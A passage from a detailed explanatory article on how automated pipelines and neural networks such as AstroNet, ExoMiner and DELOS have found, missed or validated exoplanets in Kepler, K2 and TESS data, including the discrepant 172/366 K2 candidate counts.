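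Population studies still have to count Kepler-1649c as a false positive, as *No Evidence for More Earth-sized Planets in the Habitable Zone* (2023) explains. Astronomers can correct for the Robovetter's mistakes only if they leave all its verdicts unchanged, because changing just the ones that someone happened to check would make the measured completeness wrong.

The Robovetter also rejected 44 of the 2,279 planets in the catalogue that astronomers had already confirmed or validated. Thompson and colleagues consider most of these rejections clear mistakes. For three validated planets, however, including Kepler-367c, new evidence suggested that the signal came from somewhere other than the target star.

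The step that removes regular waves from the light curve can also distort transits. It distorted those of Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that orbits its star every 0.84 days, so badly that the Robovetter no longer recognised their shape. The pipeline still detected the planet, which astronomers had known about since 2011, but a weaker signal with such a short period could disappear completely.

**Some planets had too few transits.** Kepler's search required at least three. Kepler-62f, which is about 1.4 times as wide as Earth, has a 267-day orbit, so Kepler recorded four transits. One fell at the edge of a gap in the data, and another came when signals from other stars also dipped, a sign of an instrument error. The Robovetter discarded both, which left only two. For a planet with Mars's 687-day orbit, Kepler could have recorded three transits only if the first came within 46 days of the start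 of observations, a chance of about one in 15. It could not have recorded three transits of any planet with an orbit longer than 710 days.

Kepler's official search could miss a planet because it never examined the planet's star. Kepler could not send all its data to Earth, so it transmitted only the pixels around selected stars. Some of these pixels also contain light from fainter background stars, which the official search did not examine separately. In *Background exoplanet candidates in the original Kepler field*, Bienias and Szabó (2025) searched the pixels one at a time for eclipsing binaries and pulsating stars, and also found seven possible hot Jupiters with periods of 2.5 to 4.8 days. They used a simple program that looked for at least three unusually low measurements, then inspected the results by eye.

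The evidence for some of these seven candidates is limited. Tests of where the light came from gave mixed results for two and were impossible for two others, because there were too few usable pixels or the area was too crowded. Bienias and Szabó expect perhaps four or five of the seven to be real, based on the usual false positive rate for this kind of planet.

The team also excluded 975 pairs of stars that orbit each other very closely, because they did not suit the official search's method, and left out another 89 stars by accident. The pipeline was poor at finding planets that orbit two stars, because their transits do not come at regular intervals. None of the known planets of this kind is in the DR25 catalogue.

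### Did human researchers overlook these planets?

"Overlooked by human researchers" describes most of these cases poorly. People inspected signals for Kepler's early catalogues, but the process was fully automatic by the end of the mission. The signal from KOI-5727.01 never reached the vetting stage. The software made the mistake with Kepler-1649c, and people corrected it. The background stars had not been part of the search.

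Astronomers chose the threshold, the three-transit minimum and the Robovetter's limits. They knew these rules would exclude some real planets and accepted that loss to control false alarms. The outdated star position that spoiled the light curve of Kepler-1649 is the closest thing to an oversight.

Even the later inspection by eye covered only part of what the software had rejected, because the group reviewed only Kepler Objects of Interest, a list of signals that looked at least somewhat like transits. The DR25 list has 8,054 entries, including the 4,034 candidates, so about 24,500 of the 32,534 threshold-crossing events were not on it. Most of those events are probably noise, but given the Robovetter's measured completeness, a few are likely to be planets.

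## New planets found in Kepler and K2 data, 2017 to 2021

Software had found new planets in the Kepler archive years before the May 2026 reports. Three searches published between 2017 and 2021 found signals that were on no earlier list. Two of them used neural networks, and each led to two new planets. The third used hand-written rules and produced hundreds of candidates, including the 172 that NASA announced in December 2021.

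### AstroNet

*Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning* (Shallue and Vanderburg, 2017) introduced AstroNet, a neural network that classifies whether a signal in Kepler data is a planet. A neural network is a set of simple calculations arranged in layers, where each layer uses the results of the one before. AstroNet takes in the folded light curve itself and learns from examples which features matter, whereas the Robovetter applies tests that people designed.

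AstroNet receives each light curve in two forms. The "global view" shows the whole orbit as 2,001 points, so it can reveal a second dip half an orbit later, a common sign of two stars eclipsing each other. On a one-year orbit, however, each point covers more than four hours, and a transit may fill only two or three points. The "local view" therefore uses 201 points to show just the dip and up to four transit lengths on either side. This makes it easier to tell a planet's U-shaped dip from the V shape of a grazing eclipse. Both views are rescaled so that normal brightness is 0 and the lowest point is −1, so AstroNet receives information about the shape of a dip but not its depth.

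AstroNet is a convolutional network, a type that looks for the same small pattern at every position along its input. With a pattern three points wide, the calculation at each position is:

output = the larger of 0 and (a × previous point + b × this point + c × next point + d)

Suppose a, b, c and d are 1, −2, 1 and 0. A narrow dip with the values 0, −1, 0 gives an output of 2, while a flat stretch or a steady slope gives 0, so these values detect dips. Other layers keep only the largest output in each neighbourhood, so a small shift in a dip's position makes little difference. Later layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones. The last few layers combine the two views into a score between 0 (a false positive) and 1 (a planet).

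The numbers in these patterns started out random, and a training program adjusted them in small steps to bring the scores closer to the correct answers for a set of labelled signals. The labels came from an earlier Kepler catalogue and relied largely on human judgement. They covered 3,600 planet candidates, 9,596 astronomical false positives and 2,541 signals from other causes. Shallue and Vanderburg used 80% of these for training, 10% for choosing the network's design and 10% for the final test. They noticed a few wrong labels, including two eclipsing binaries listed as planets, but assumed that such mistakes had little effect.

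Hiding one part of a light curve at a time showed what AstroNet had learned. Its score fell to zero when a planet's transit was hidden. The score rose when the second dip of an eclipsing binary was hidden, so the network had learned to treat a second dip as evidence against a planet.

### What the 98.8% figure measured

AstroNet scores a randomly chosen planet higher than a randomly chosen false positive 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.0% when signals scoring above 0.5 were classified as planets. Later papers often mistakenly give the 98.8% figure as its accuracy.

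The two measures can differ widely. If a program gives two planets scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and two false positives scores of 0.2 and 0.1, it ranks them perfectly. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it rejects all four, so its accuracy is only 50%. A program can also have high accuracy without finding any planets. About 77% of AstroNet's labelled signals were not planets, so a program that rejected everything would be about 77% accurate.

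Shallue and Vanderburg compared AstroNet with the Robovetter on the same test signals and on the Kepler team's artificial data:

| Measure | AstroNet | Robovetter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, real signals | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy, real signals | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Artificial planets accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Artificial signals from neighbouring stars wrongly accepted | 90% | 47% |
| Artificial eclipsing binaries wrongly accepted | 65% | 37% |
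| False alarms from upside-down light curves wrongly accepted | 3.2% | 0.5% |

AstroNet ranked real signals better than the Robovetter but did worse on every other measure. The comparison on artificial data is somewhat unfair, because the Kepler team had tuned the Robovetter on those data and AstroNet had not been trained on similar data. AstroNet did poorly with neighbouring stars because it had no information about where in the image the light came from. Shallue and Vanderburg concluded that AstroNet was not ready to classify signals without human supervision.

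### Kepler-90i and Kepler-80g

They then looked for new planets around 670 stars that already had at least two known planets or candidates. Planets in the same system often orbit in nearly the same plane, so if two cross the star as seen from Earth, others probably do too.

The astronomers removed the transits of the known planets, then ran a conventional box search for new signals. They set the detection limit at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, compared with 7.1 in the official search. The box search found 513 new signals, about three for every four stars. At the same rate, a search of all 200,000 Kepler stars would find about 150,000 signals, too many to inspect by eye. AstroNet scored 30 of the 513 above 0.5 and nine above 0.8.

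The astronomers examined the nine in more detail. One was the true period of a candidate that was already listed at twice that period, and another was probably left over from a known planet whose transits come at irregular times. The Kepler team's own final search later found a third. The four highest scores, all above 0.9, belonged to signals from the stars Kepler-90, Kepler-647, Kepler-534 and Kepler-80. The dip at Kepler-647 seemed to grow deeper over the years, which can happen when light from another star leaks into the measurement. Kepler-534 appeared to have a close companion star that could have caused its signal. That left two planets:

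| | Kepler-90i | Kepler-80g |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital period (days) | 14.45 | 14.65 |
| Radius (Earth = 1) | 1.32 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.14 |
| Star's radius (Sun = 1) | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| AstroNet's score | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Kepler-90i dims its star by only about 90 parts per million. A single transit had a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.9, too weak to detect on its own, but Kepler could have recorded about 98 of them. It was the eighth planet found around Kepler-90, which gave the star as many known planets as the Sun. All eight orbit Kepler-90 within about the Earth's distance from the Sun.

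Kepler-80 has two faint companion stars, the closer one 1.7 arcseconds away. If that companion had caused the 250-parts-per-million dip, the centre of the light would have moved during each transit by 1.7 arcseconds × 0.00025, or 0.42 thousandths of an arcsecond. The measured movement was about 0.1 thousandths, with an uncertainty of 0.13 thousandths, so the dip almost certainly came from Kepler-80 itself.

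Shallue and Vanderburg validated both planets with vespa, a program that does the same job as TRICERATOPS. The false positive probability was 0.5% for Kepler-90i and 0.2% for Kepler-80g. Correcting for the other planets in each system lowered both figures to below 0.01%, because false positives are much rarer around stars with several known planets.

There is also independent evidence for Kepler-80g. The orbits of its neighbours follow a regular pattern called a resonant chain, which can be used to predict the period of the next planet out:

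1 / next period = 2 / 9.52 days − 1 / 7.05 days

These rounded periods give 14.65 days. The exact periods give a prediction within 100 seconds of the measured period. The astronomers had calculated six possible periods, because the pattern can take several forms, but a random signal would be very unlikely to match any of them so closely.

Both planets had signals above the official limit of 7.1, so the official search was designed to detect signals that strong. The lower threshold helped because a search can underestimate a signal's strength. In tests, the official search recovered only 26% of artificial planets whose signals had an expected strength between 7.1 and 8.

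AstroNet ranked the signals in this discovery. The box search had already detected both planets, and the astronomers looked at all 513 signals themselves to check that the ranking made sense. They could have found the two planets without a neural network, although searching every Kepler star would have required one or something similar.

### A second network for K2

K2's data are noisier than Kepler's. With only two working reaction wheels, the telescope slowly rolled out of position and fired its thrusters about every six hours to turn back. This roll moved stars across the pixels, which changed their measured brightness over a few hours, about as long as a transit lasts.

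In *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning II* (2019), Dattilo, Vanderburg and colleagues adapted AstroNet to K2 data to create AstroNet-K2. The original design failed to learn anything useful from K2 signals, so they first adjusted it using Kepler light curves cut to 80 days. They used fewer points in both views because K2 observed each star for a shorter time. They also gave the network two extra numbers: the planet's size relative to its star, and how far from the centre of the star's disc it crosses.

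The training examples came from the group's own K2 searches. Vanderburg had sorted most of the signals quickly by eye, and the group then studied the promising ones more carefully. They left out signals they could not decide on, so the test was easier than a real search. They also left out planets that are breaking apart. Dattilo, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas, said in The Texas Scientist's *Exoplanet A.I* that the network might not recognise unusual planetary systems.

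AstroNet-K2 was 97.8% accurate, but nearly all K2 signals are false positives, so even a small error rate lets many through. When the group set the limit for accepting a signal low enough to keep more than 90% of the planet candidates in the test, only 40% of the accepted signals were candidates, and the rest were false positives. A limit high enough to exclude every false positive would have missed 80% of the candidates.

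The group therefore used AstroNet-K2 to shorten the list for people to check. Discarding everything that scored below 0.01 removed 85% of the false positives in the test and lost only one planet. The group applied this limit to 22,050 signals that nobody had examined. These were weaker signals from stars whose strongest signal had turned out to be false, and the group had skipped them to save time. Of these, 826 scored above 0.01.

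More than a quarter of the 826 came from one 80-day observing period, during which Mars passed through the telescope's view. Its light made the background near some stars about 150 times brighter, which caused false dips stronger than any planet's. Such false dips hid two real planets. K2-293b orbits its star every 13.1 days and K2-294b every 2.5 days, and Dattilo and colleagues describe both as super-Earths, planets somewhat larger than Earth. Spectra and high-resolution images from ground-based telescopes helped the group validate them. The group did not measure the planets' masses, although The Texas Scientist says these observations "confirmed" them.

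The network gave K2-293b a score of 0.98 but K2-294b only 0.35. The usual limit of 0.5 would have excluded K2-294b, so finding it required both a lower limit and the human check that followed.

These two planets fit the phrase "overlooked by human researchers" better than most. The search software had recorded both signals, but they were among about 20,000 that the astronomers had decided not to check, expecting to miss a handful of planets as a result.

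### The catalogue behind NASA's 172 candidates

*Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18* (Zink, Hardegree-Ullman and colleagues, 2021) contains the first catalogue from a fully automated search of nearly all the K2 data. Earlier K2 searches had needed people to inspect signals. Zink and colleagues wanted to measure their catalogue's errors, as the Kepler team had done for its final catalogue.

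The software searched 377,163 targets. It first corrected for the telescope's rolling and removed slow drifts, then looked for box-shaped dips in brightness that occurred at least three times. It also counted how many stars dimmed at each moment of the mission and ignored moments when too many did, because planets around different stars do not transit in unison. The search produced 140,046 signals.

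A program called EDI-Vetter then judged these signals. It is a set of explicit rules, many of them adapted from the Robovetter. One rule accepts a signal only if:

planet radius / star radius + impact parameter ≤ 1.04

The impact parameter is the distance from the centre of the star's disc to the planet's path across it, where 0 is the centre and 1 is the edge. A planet a tenth as wide as its star that crosses halfway out scores 0.6 (0.5 + 0.1) and passes. A companion star half as wide as the target that crosses near the edge, at 0.9, scores 1.4 (0.9 + 0.5), so the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects some real planets, such as a Jupiter-sized planet that only grazes a star like the Sun.

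Other rules deal with K2's particular faults. For example, the program rejects a signal if the measurements are much noisier during the dip than outside it, because a planet would not change the noise. Only 1,046 signals passed every test. The software then processed each of these light curves 50 more times, and 806 signals passed in more than half of the runs. Some were duplicates from stars that K2 had observed more than once, so the final list has 747 candidates.

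The group used a random forest to estimate the properties of the stars, but no machine learning to decide which signals were planets. They used Gaussian processes only to remove slow drifts from the light curves, whereas RAVEN uses them to classify signals. NASA called the system "fully automated" and did not mention AI. Syfy's *366 more exoplanets we never knew existed have emerged from the dark* called it "the AI".

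Automation let the group measure the catalogue's errors. When they added artificial planets to the data, the software found at most 61% of them overall, even when the signals were strong. The figure ranged from 22% in the most crowded part of the sky to 77% in one of the emptiest. When they turned the light curves upside down, 77 false alarms passed as candidates. The real search had accepted 806 signals, so about one in eleven is probably a false alarm, a reliability of 91%. They estimate that background eclipsing binaries account for less than another 5%.

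The list also includes 28 objects more than 30 times as wide as Earth, or nearly three times as wide as Jupiter. Zink and colleagues say these are probably not planets. They kept the objects on the list because the vetting deliberately ignored the sizes of the stars, so that other astronomers could recalculate the planets' sizes once they had better measurements.

### 172, 366 or 372 new candidates

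The announcements give three different numbers for the new candidates:

| Source | New candidates |
|---|---|
| Zink's conference slides, June 2021 | 372 |
| Published paper and UCLA release | 366 |
| NASA, Caltech and the NASA Exoplanet Archive, December 2021 | 172 |

Zink gave a figure of 372 in *Gone, But Not Forgotten* (2021), before the catalogue was finished. UCLA, where Zink did the research, gave the published figure of 366 and said another 381 were already known, which makes 747 in total. UCLA's headline called the 366 "possible new exoplanets", but the text omitted "possible".

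The figure of 172 refers to the same catalogue. Like the paper, NASA also gives a total of 747 candidates and 18 new systems with more than one planet. Caltech's news release also used 172. The number matches a 3 December entry in the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *2021 Exoplanet Archive News* (2021), recording the addition of 172 new K2 candidates from the catalogue.

None of these sources explains why NASA's archive added 172 candidates rather than 366. It may have left out signals that other groups had listed in the meantime, or those marked as doubtful in the catalogue after inspection. Both explanations are guesses. It is therefore safer to cite both figures, the 366 new candidates that the catalogue reported and the 172 that the archive added.

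If the May 2026 accounts that named Kepler were about this catalogue, they came more than four years after it and were wrong to call the system AI, at least in the sense of machine learning.

### What happened to the candidates

The main follow-up study came a few months later. Christiansen, Bhure and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling K2. V. Statistical Validation of 60 New Exoplanets From K2 Campaigns*, began with all 747 candidates and set aside 273 that were already known planets.

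| Step | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Not yet known to be planets | 474 |
| Rejected by eye | 145 |
| Kept after inspection | 329 |
| Tested for validation | 91 |
| Validated as planets | 60 |

The 145 rejected signals looked like variable stars, eclipsing binaries or instrument errors. They make up 19% of the full catalogue, more than expected from the error rates measured by the software. Those rates did not cover every kind of false positive, and the astronomers may also have rejected some real planets.

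For each candidate, the group required a spectrum that showed only one star, a sharp image with no sign of a companion, and a false positive probability below 1%. They also checked whether the centre of the light moved during the dips. K2's unsteady pointing had made this check difficult before, and astronomers had to withdraw several validated K2 planets that turned out to be eclipsing binaries.

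The 60 validated planets include five small ones around the red dwarf K2-384. The other 31 remained candidates, including four Earth-sized ones around EPIC 211428897, the star with the most candidates in the catalogue. That star has a companion within half an arcsecond, so astronomers cannot tell which of the two stars each candidate orbits.

Some of the 60 validated planets had already appeared as candidates in earlier lists, so the study validated fewer than 60 of the 366 new candidates.

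There is no published count of how many of the 366, or of NASA's 172, are now validated, confirmed or rejected. The NASA Exoplanet Archive updates the status of each K2 candidate individually, but its totals give a rough upper limit on the number validated or confirmed. It listed 467 K2 planets from all searches in September 2021 and now lists 549, a net gain of 82. The 60 planets from the follow-up study would account for most of that gain. Unless the archive has also removed many K2 planets, no more than about 80 of the 366 can have been validated or confirmed, so most are either still candidates or rejected.

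## Validating planets already on Kepler's candidate list

Kepler's main mission, like K2, left many candidates that nobody had confirmed or ruled out. Most of their stars are too faint for radial velocity measurements, so astronomers have validated a large share of Kepler's planets without any follow-up, as *Rescuing Kepler's False Positives* notes. Using machine learning, Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas validated 50 planets this way in 2020, and the NASA group behind ExoMiner validated 301 in 2021. Both groups' programs only classified signals that Kepler's pipeline had already detected, although some news reports presented the results as discoveries by AI.

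### The program behind most validated planets

Before 2020, most validations relied on vespa, the program that Shallue and Vanderburg used for Kepler-90i. It describes a dip as a trapezoid defined by its depth, duration and steepness. It then simulates planets and several kinds of eclipsing binary, and calculates how common each is and how often each would produce such a trapezoid.

Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest*, ran vespa on 7,056 signals. They found that 1,935 had a false positive probability below 1%, including 1,284 newly validated planets, and that another 428 were likely false positives.

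By 2020, more than 30% of the roughly 4,000 known exoplanets were validated planets, and the program vespa had validated the large majority of those, according to Armstrong and colleagues. A flaw in vespa could therefore distort many studies of how planets form and how common they are, so the group wanted an independent method.

### Fifty planets from four classifiers

The group trained their classifiers on 2,274 planets, 3,100 astronomical false positives and 2,959 signals from other causes. They tested several types of classifier and kept four:

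- a Gaussian process classifier, the type that RAVEN later used;
- a random forest;
- "extra trees", a variant of the random forest that chooses its yes-or-no tests more randomly;
- a small neural network.

All four classifiers received the same 38 measurements of each signal and its star. The Gaussian process classifier also received the folded light curve around the dip, while the others received a summary of the dip's shape. In tests, the Gaussian process classifier recognised 99.5% of the planets, and 98.4% of the signals it classified as planets were planets.

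The Gaussian process classifier produces probabilities directly, but the researchers had to calibrate the scores of the other three classifiers. They sorted signals into bins by score and counted how many in each bin were planets. If 90 of 100 signals with scores near 0.8 were planets, for example, a score of 0.8 would become a probability of 90%.

Reducing the random error in these counts to 1% takes 10,000 planets, more than four times as many as the group had. They created 10,000 artificial planets and 10,000 artificial false positives by blending the measurements of pairs of similar signals from the same class. This made the calibration more precise but not necessarily more accurate, because the blends share any bias in the original examples.

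The group then combined the probabilities with priors, a calculation that RAVEN later adapted. To validate a candidate, they required a probability above 99% from each of the four classifiers and a signal-to-noise ratio above 10.5, compared with Kepler's detection limit of 7.1. They excluded signals that didn't resemble the training examples, as well as stars with a known companion bright enough to cause the dip.

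Eighty-three new candidates passed. As a final check, the group ran vespa on them with updated stellar data. They validated the 50 with a false positive probability below 1%, but not the other 33.

### Why the group advised against relying on one method

Armstrong and colleagues also compared their Gaussian process classifier with existing vespa results for Kepler's whole list. The two agreed on whether a signal was more likely a planet or a false positive in only 73% of cases. Sometimes each method was at least 99% sure of the opposite answer:

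| Disagreement | Signals | Status in Kepler's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: planet; vespa: false positive | 31 | 24 are confirmed planets |
| Classifier: false positive; vespa: planet | 399 | 375 are false positives |

The catalogue mostly supports the classifier. Some of the signals that vespa rated as planets were obvious stellar eclipses, and others came from the wrong position in the sky. But the comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on the same catalogue and because astronomers are supposed to use vespa only on signals that have passed Kepler's other tests.

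When both methods gave intermediate probabilities that a candidate was a planet, the values were not correlated. A 60% probability from one method is therefore little help in predicting the other's result, and the group warned against using such values in population studies.

They advised against validating planets with any single fast method, including their own, until astronomers understand the disagreements. They made an exception for programs such as PASTIS, which models every explanation in detail but is too slow for long lists. The risk is greatest when astronomers validate many planets at once, because a single flaw could affect them all.

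The classifiers made some clear mistakes. Nine signals that were not on Kepler's list scored above 0.99, and all nine came from eclipsing binaries. Kepler's pipeline had removed the deeper eclipse from each light curve and then detected the shallower one as a new signal, so the measurements looked like those of a planet.

### How ExoMiner judges a signal

Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2021), in *ExoMiner*, designed a neural network around the report that Kepler's pipeline produces for each signal. Experts use this report to run a series of tests, and ExoMiner has a separate branch for each main type of data they examine:

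| Branch | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Light curve over the whole orbit | Other dips elsewhere in the orbit |
| Light curve around the dip | Whether the dip has the shape of a transit |
| Position of the light over the whole orbit, and around the dip (two branches) | Whether another star dimmed |
| Odd-numbered and even-numbered dips | Two unequal stars eclipsing each other |
| The strongest other dip in the orbit | A companion bright enough to be a star |

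The odd-even branch applies the same calculations to the odd-numbered and even-numbered dips, then subtracts one result from the other. Each branch reduces its data to four numbers. The network combines these numbers with the star's properties and other measurements to produce a score between 0 and 1.

With this design, researchers can blank out one branch at a time to see which test mattered most. One false positive scored 0.017 but would have scored 0.988 without the data on the position of the light around the dip. For 79% of false positives, the most influential branch matched the reason human reviewers had recorded.

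The training labels covered 2,291 confirmed planets (including validated ones), 3,538 false positives certified by a team of reviewers, and 24,779 signals that were not transits. The Robovetter, the rule-based program behind Kepler's final catalogue, had rejected nearly all of this last group. The ExoMiner group trained ten versions of the network, each time holding back a different tenth of the stars for testing.

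The table compares the classifiers after the group applied priors to all of them. Precision is the share of accepted signals that are planets, and recall is the share of planets that the classifier accepts.

| Classifier | Precision, limit 0.5 | Recall, limit 0.5 | Precision, limit 0.99 | Recall, limit 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroNet, retrained | 92.0% | 92.0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Gaussian process classifier | 91.0% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 66.3% |
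| Random forest | 94.2% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 79.1% |
| ExoMiner | 97.1% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 75.2% |

The group used the stricter limit for validation. In the tests, 1,727 signals scored above 0.99 and five of them were false positives.

### From 1,922 signals to 301 planets

The group applied ExoMiner to the signals on Kepler's list that were neither confirmed planets nor certified false positives:

| Step | Signals left |
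|---|---|
| Status not settled | 1,922 |
| Score above 0.99 | 368 |
| Not already validated by others | 321 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 10.5 | 301 |

They also required the signal to be listed in Kepler's catalogue as a candidate with no warning flags. This rule would have removed all five false positives in the tests.

Of the 47 planets that others had already validated, 46 were among Armstrong and colleagues' 50. ExoMiner's training labels were older than that study, so the network had not learned the study's results. However, the two methods are not fully independent, because they share many training examples and use the same priors.

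Valizadegan and colleagues decided not to use vespa as a final check. In their data, 446 of the 2,409 signals that vespa rated as at least 99% likely to be planets were false positives. They also argued that vespa's results change whenever astronomers revise the properties of the stars.

This decision affected planets such as KOI-92.01, which Armstrong and colleagues had held back because vespa gave it a 19% chance of being a false positive. ExoMiner scored it at 0.998, and it is now called Kepler-1709b. Kepler-1718b also scored 0.998, although vespa gave it an 81% chance of being a false positive. Both may well be planets, but validating them this way relies on a single method, which Armstrong and colleagues had warned against.

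If the precision measured in the tests also applies to the new planets, about one of the 301 is a false positive. The number could be higher, because most known false positives had failed at least one test, while the remaining candidates had passed Kepler's vetting. The group argue that it could be lower, because false positives are much rarer among these candidates than in the training data. They also acknowledge that ExoMiner cannot recognise brown dwarfs, and assume it misses eclipsing binaries that only high-resolution images would reveal.

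### Using a star's other planets as evidence

ExoMiner evaluates each signal separately, but a candidate is less likely to be a false positive if its star has several candidates. *Validation of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates. II* (2014) and a companion paper used this to validate most of Kepler's candidates in such systems. The authors expected more than 99% of those they validated to be real.

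Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplicity Boost Of Transit Signal Classifiers*, added this evidence to an improved version of ExoMiner. They fitted a formula to 6,181 signals of known status, counting the other signals from the same star:

odds of a planet = odds from the signal's own score × 7.7^(known planets) × 4.9^(unclassified signals) × 0.18^(known false positives)

For example, if a signal's own score gives it a 50% chance of being a planet, one known planet around the same star raises that chance to 89%, and two raise it to 98%.

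The effect is so strong because, in the catalogue, only 28% of the signals that were alone around their star were planets, compared with 99% of those whose star had one other signal that was a known planet. But part of this difference may come from the labels, because astronomers had already validated many planets on the grounds that they shared a star with others.

The group applied the formula to 1,570 unclassified signals and validated 69 new planets, bringing the two studies' total to 370. Only eight of the 69 would have passed on their own scores. Four of the 69 orbit the same star, Kepler-1987, which had no previously known planets. Their individual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, but each planet counted as evidence for the other three, which raised all four scores above 0.99.

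The method can also make a false positive look like a planet. ExoMiner gave KOI-2433.05, a signal from a background object, a score of 0.000016. Because the star has three known planets and two unclassified signals, the formula raised the score to 0.987, just below the limit. To guard against such cases, the group required a score of at least 0.5 from ExoMiner itself and at least a 99% probability that the dip came from the target star. They also excluded weak signals, which ruled out 77 candidates that had passed every other test.

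### ExoMiner++ and its 7,330 signals

In 2021 the group tested a basic version of ExoMiner, trained only on Kepler data, on 407 TESS signals of known status. Its precision was 88% and its recall 74%, but it correctly classified only 32 of the 89 planets first discovered with TESS. Classifying TESS signals is difficult partly because the telescope often records only a few transits. If one of two transits falls in a gap in the data, the odd-even test compares a dip with a flat line, and the planet looks like an eclipsing binary.

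*ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2025) adapted the network to the stars that TESS observes every two minutes. It used Kepler's more reliable labels to help train the network and added inputs, including the times when the spacecraft adjusted its reaction wheels and images that show where the light dimmed.

ExoMiner++ classified 7,330 of 147,568 unlabelled signals as planet candidates. This does not mean that it found 7,000 planets. The TESS pipeline searches individual sectors as well as combinations of them, so it can detect the same planet many times. The 7,330 signals correspond to 1,987 objects:

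| Status of the object | Number |
|---|---|
| Already on the mission's list | 1,868 |
| Already on the community list | 69 |
| New candidate | 50 |

The 50 new objects are candidates and have not been validated as planets. The catalogue mainly helps astronomers decide what to observe next. ExoMiner++ gave the same classification to 1,797 of the 2,506 planet candidates on the mission's list, so astronomers could give the other 28% a lower priority.

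*ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and Jenkins, 2026) extended the network to light curves from TESS's full-frame images, the type of data that RAVEN searched. It added an input image showing the positions and brightness of known neighbouring stars, which helps the network recognise dips that come from a neighbour instead of the target star. Like the earlier versions, this version classifies signals that a conventional search has already detected.

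### Errors inherited from training labels

The main objection to these programs is that they learn from earlier decisions by people and software and may repeat their mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that vespa had validated about half of the known planets on Kepler's list, so any bias in vespa could carry over to their classifiers. The 2023 version of ExoMiner was trained on 352 more planets than the original, mainly because the group had added those validated by Armstrong and colleagues' classifiers and by the original ExoMiner.

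Ordinary tests cannot reveal systematic errors in the training labels because the test signals were labeled in the same way. If reviewers had consistently mistaken one type of eclipsing binary for a planet, the network would learn to make the same mistake, and the test would count its answers as correct.

The ExoMiner group tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping planet and false-positive labels in the training data. With 40% of these labels swapped, the network still classified most signals correctly, but with much less confidence. With the original labels, about 160 test signals scored above 0.99. Swapping 2% of the labels reduced this to about 30, and swapping 4% left almost none. So if the real labels contained many random errors, ExoMiner would probably have validated very few planets. The group point out that the test did not cover systematic errors, which could make the network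 confidently wrong.

They also tested ExoMiner on 310 planets that astronomers had confirmed with radial velocity measurements. It classified 95.5% of them as planets at the usual threshold of 0.5. This is better evidence because these labels do not depend on validation, but the test does not show that ExoMiner rejects unfamiliar false positives.

Both groups found cases in which a classifier contradicted a label and was probably right. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that two supposedly confirmed planets, KOI-2708.01 and KOI-697.01, were false positives after their classifier gave them very low scores. ExoMiner gave a high score to KOI-82.06, which reviewers had certified as a false positive. The original reviewer later agreed that this was a mistake, caused by a star so bright that it saturated the detector.

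Armstrong and colleagues proposed replacing the old labels with simulated training examples, as RAVEN later did.

### Validated planets that turned out to be something else

Astronomers have withdrawn some validated planets. *Characterization of low-mass companions to Kepler objects of interest observed with APOGEE-N* (2023) used spectra to show that eight systems listed as having confirmed planets were false positives. Seven of the objects in that study had passed validation with vespa in 2016. Astronomers did not yet have Gaia's measurements and may have underestimated the stars' sizes, which would have made the companions seem small enough to be planets.

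Follow-up observations also ruled out six validated K2 planets, according to *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars in K2 Campaigns* (2018). Three of these supposed planets were very large, and vespa's model had fitted their light curves very poorly.

The 2023 ExoMiner study lists five more withdrawn planets: Kepler-486b, Kepler-492b, Kepler-699b, Kepler-840b and Kepler-854b. The group knew they had been withdrawn but left them labelled as planets in the training data, because five wrong labels among thousands would have little effect. Judging by their catalogue numbers, astronomers had accepted all five as planets before either machine-learning project.

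The known withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about the planets these newer programs validated. Radial velocity measurements most easily expose false positives that are companion stars or brown dwarfs. These usually look like giant planets, but only seven of ExoMiner's 301 planets are more than five times as wide as Earth. For most of the others, the star is too faint and the planet too small for astronomers to measure the planet's mass, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

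## Looking for the weakest signals in Kepler data

A planet on an orbit like Earth's crosses its star only three or four times in Kepler's four-year record, and noise can easily imitate so few dips in the star's light. In 2025 and 2026, four groups of astronomers searched the light curves again for planets on long orbits. Two groups used neural networks and have so far found four new candidates, all more than two and a half times as wide as Earth. The other two used a better statistical description of the noise. They mainly improved the existing list of candidates, partly by showing that some of its most Earth-like entries are probably false alarms.

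### A neural network that scores every trial period

AstroNet and ExoMiner classify signals that a conventional search has already detected, so they cannot find a planet that the search missed. *DELOS*, the May 2026 paper by Liu, Ge and others at the Shanghai Astronomical Observatory, describes a program that does not need the conventional search. DELOS folds a star's light curve at thousands of trial periods and scores each folded curve from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like a transit. A peak in the scores marks a possible planet.

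The group limited the search to periods of 100 to 150 days. A planet in this range transits about nine to fifteen times in four years, which is enough to test the method but few enough that a small planet's signal is weak. They plan to extend the search to one-year orbits later. The number of trial periods comes from a simple formula:

trial periods = 2 × length of record / length of shortest transit

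Kepler's record is about 1,460 days long, and the shortest known transits in this range last 0.05 days, or 72 minutes. The formula gives 2 × 1,460 / 0.05 = 58,400 trial periods. They are 74 seconds apart, so the one closest to the true period is off by at most 37 seconds. Over 14 orbits, this error shifts the last dip by less than nine minutes, and the dips still line up. The spacing is finer than necessary, since a more efficient scheme covers the same range with 7,567 periods.

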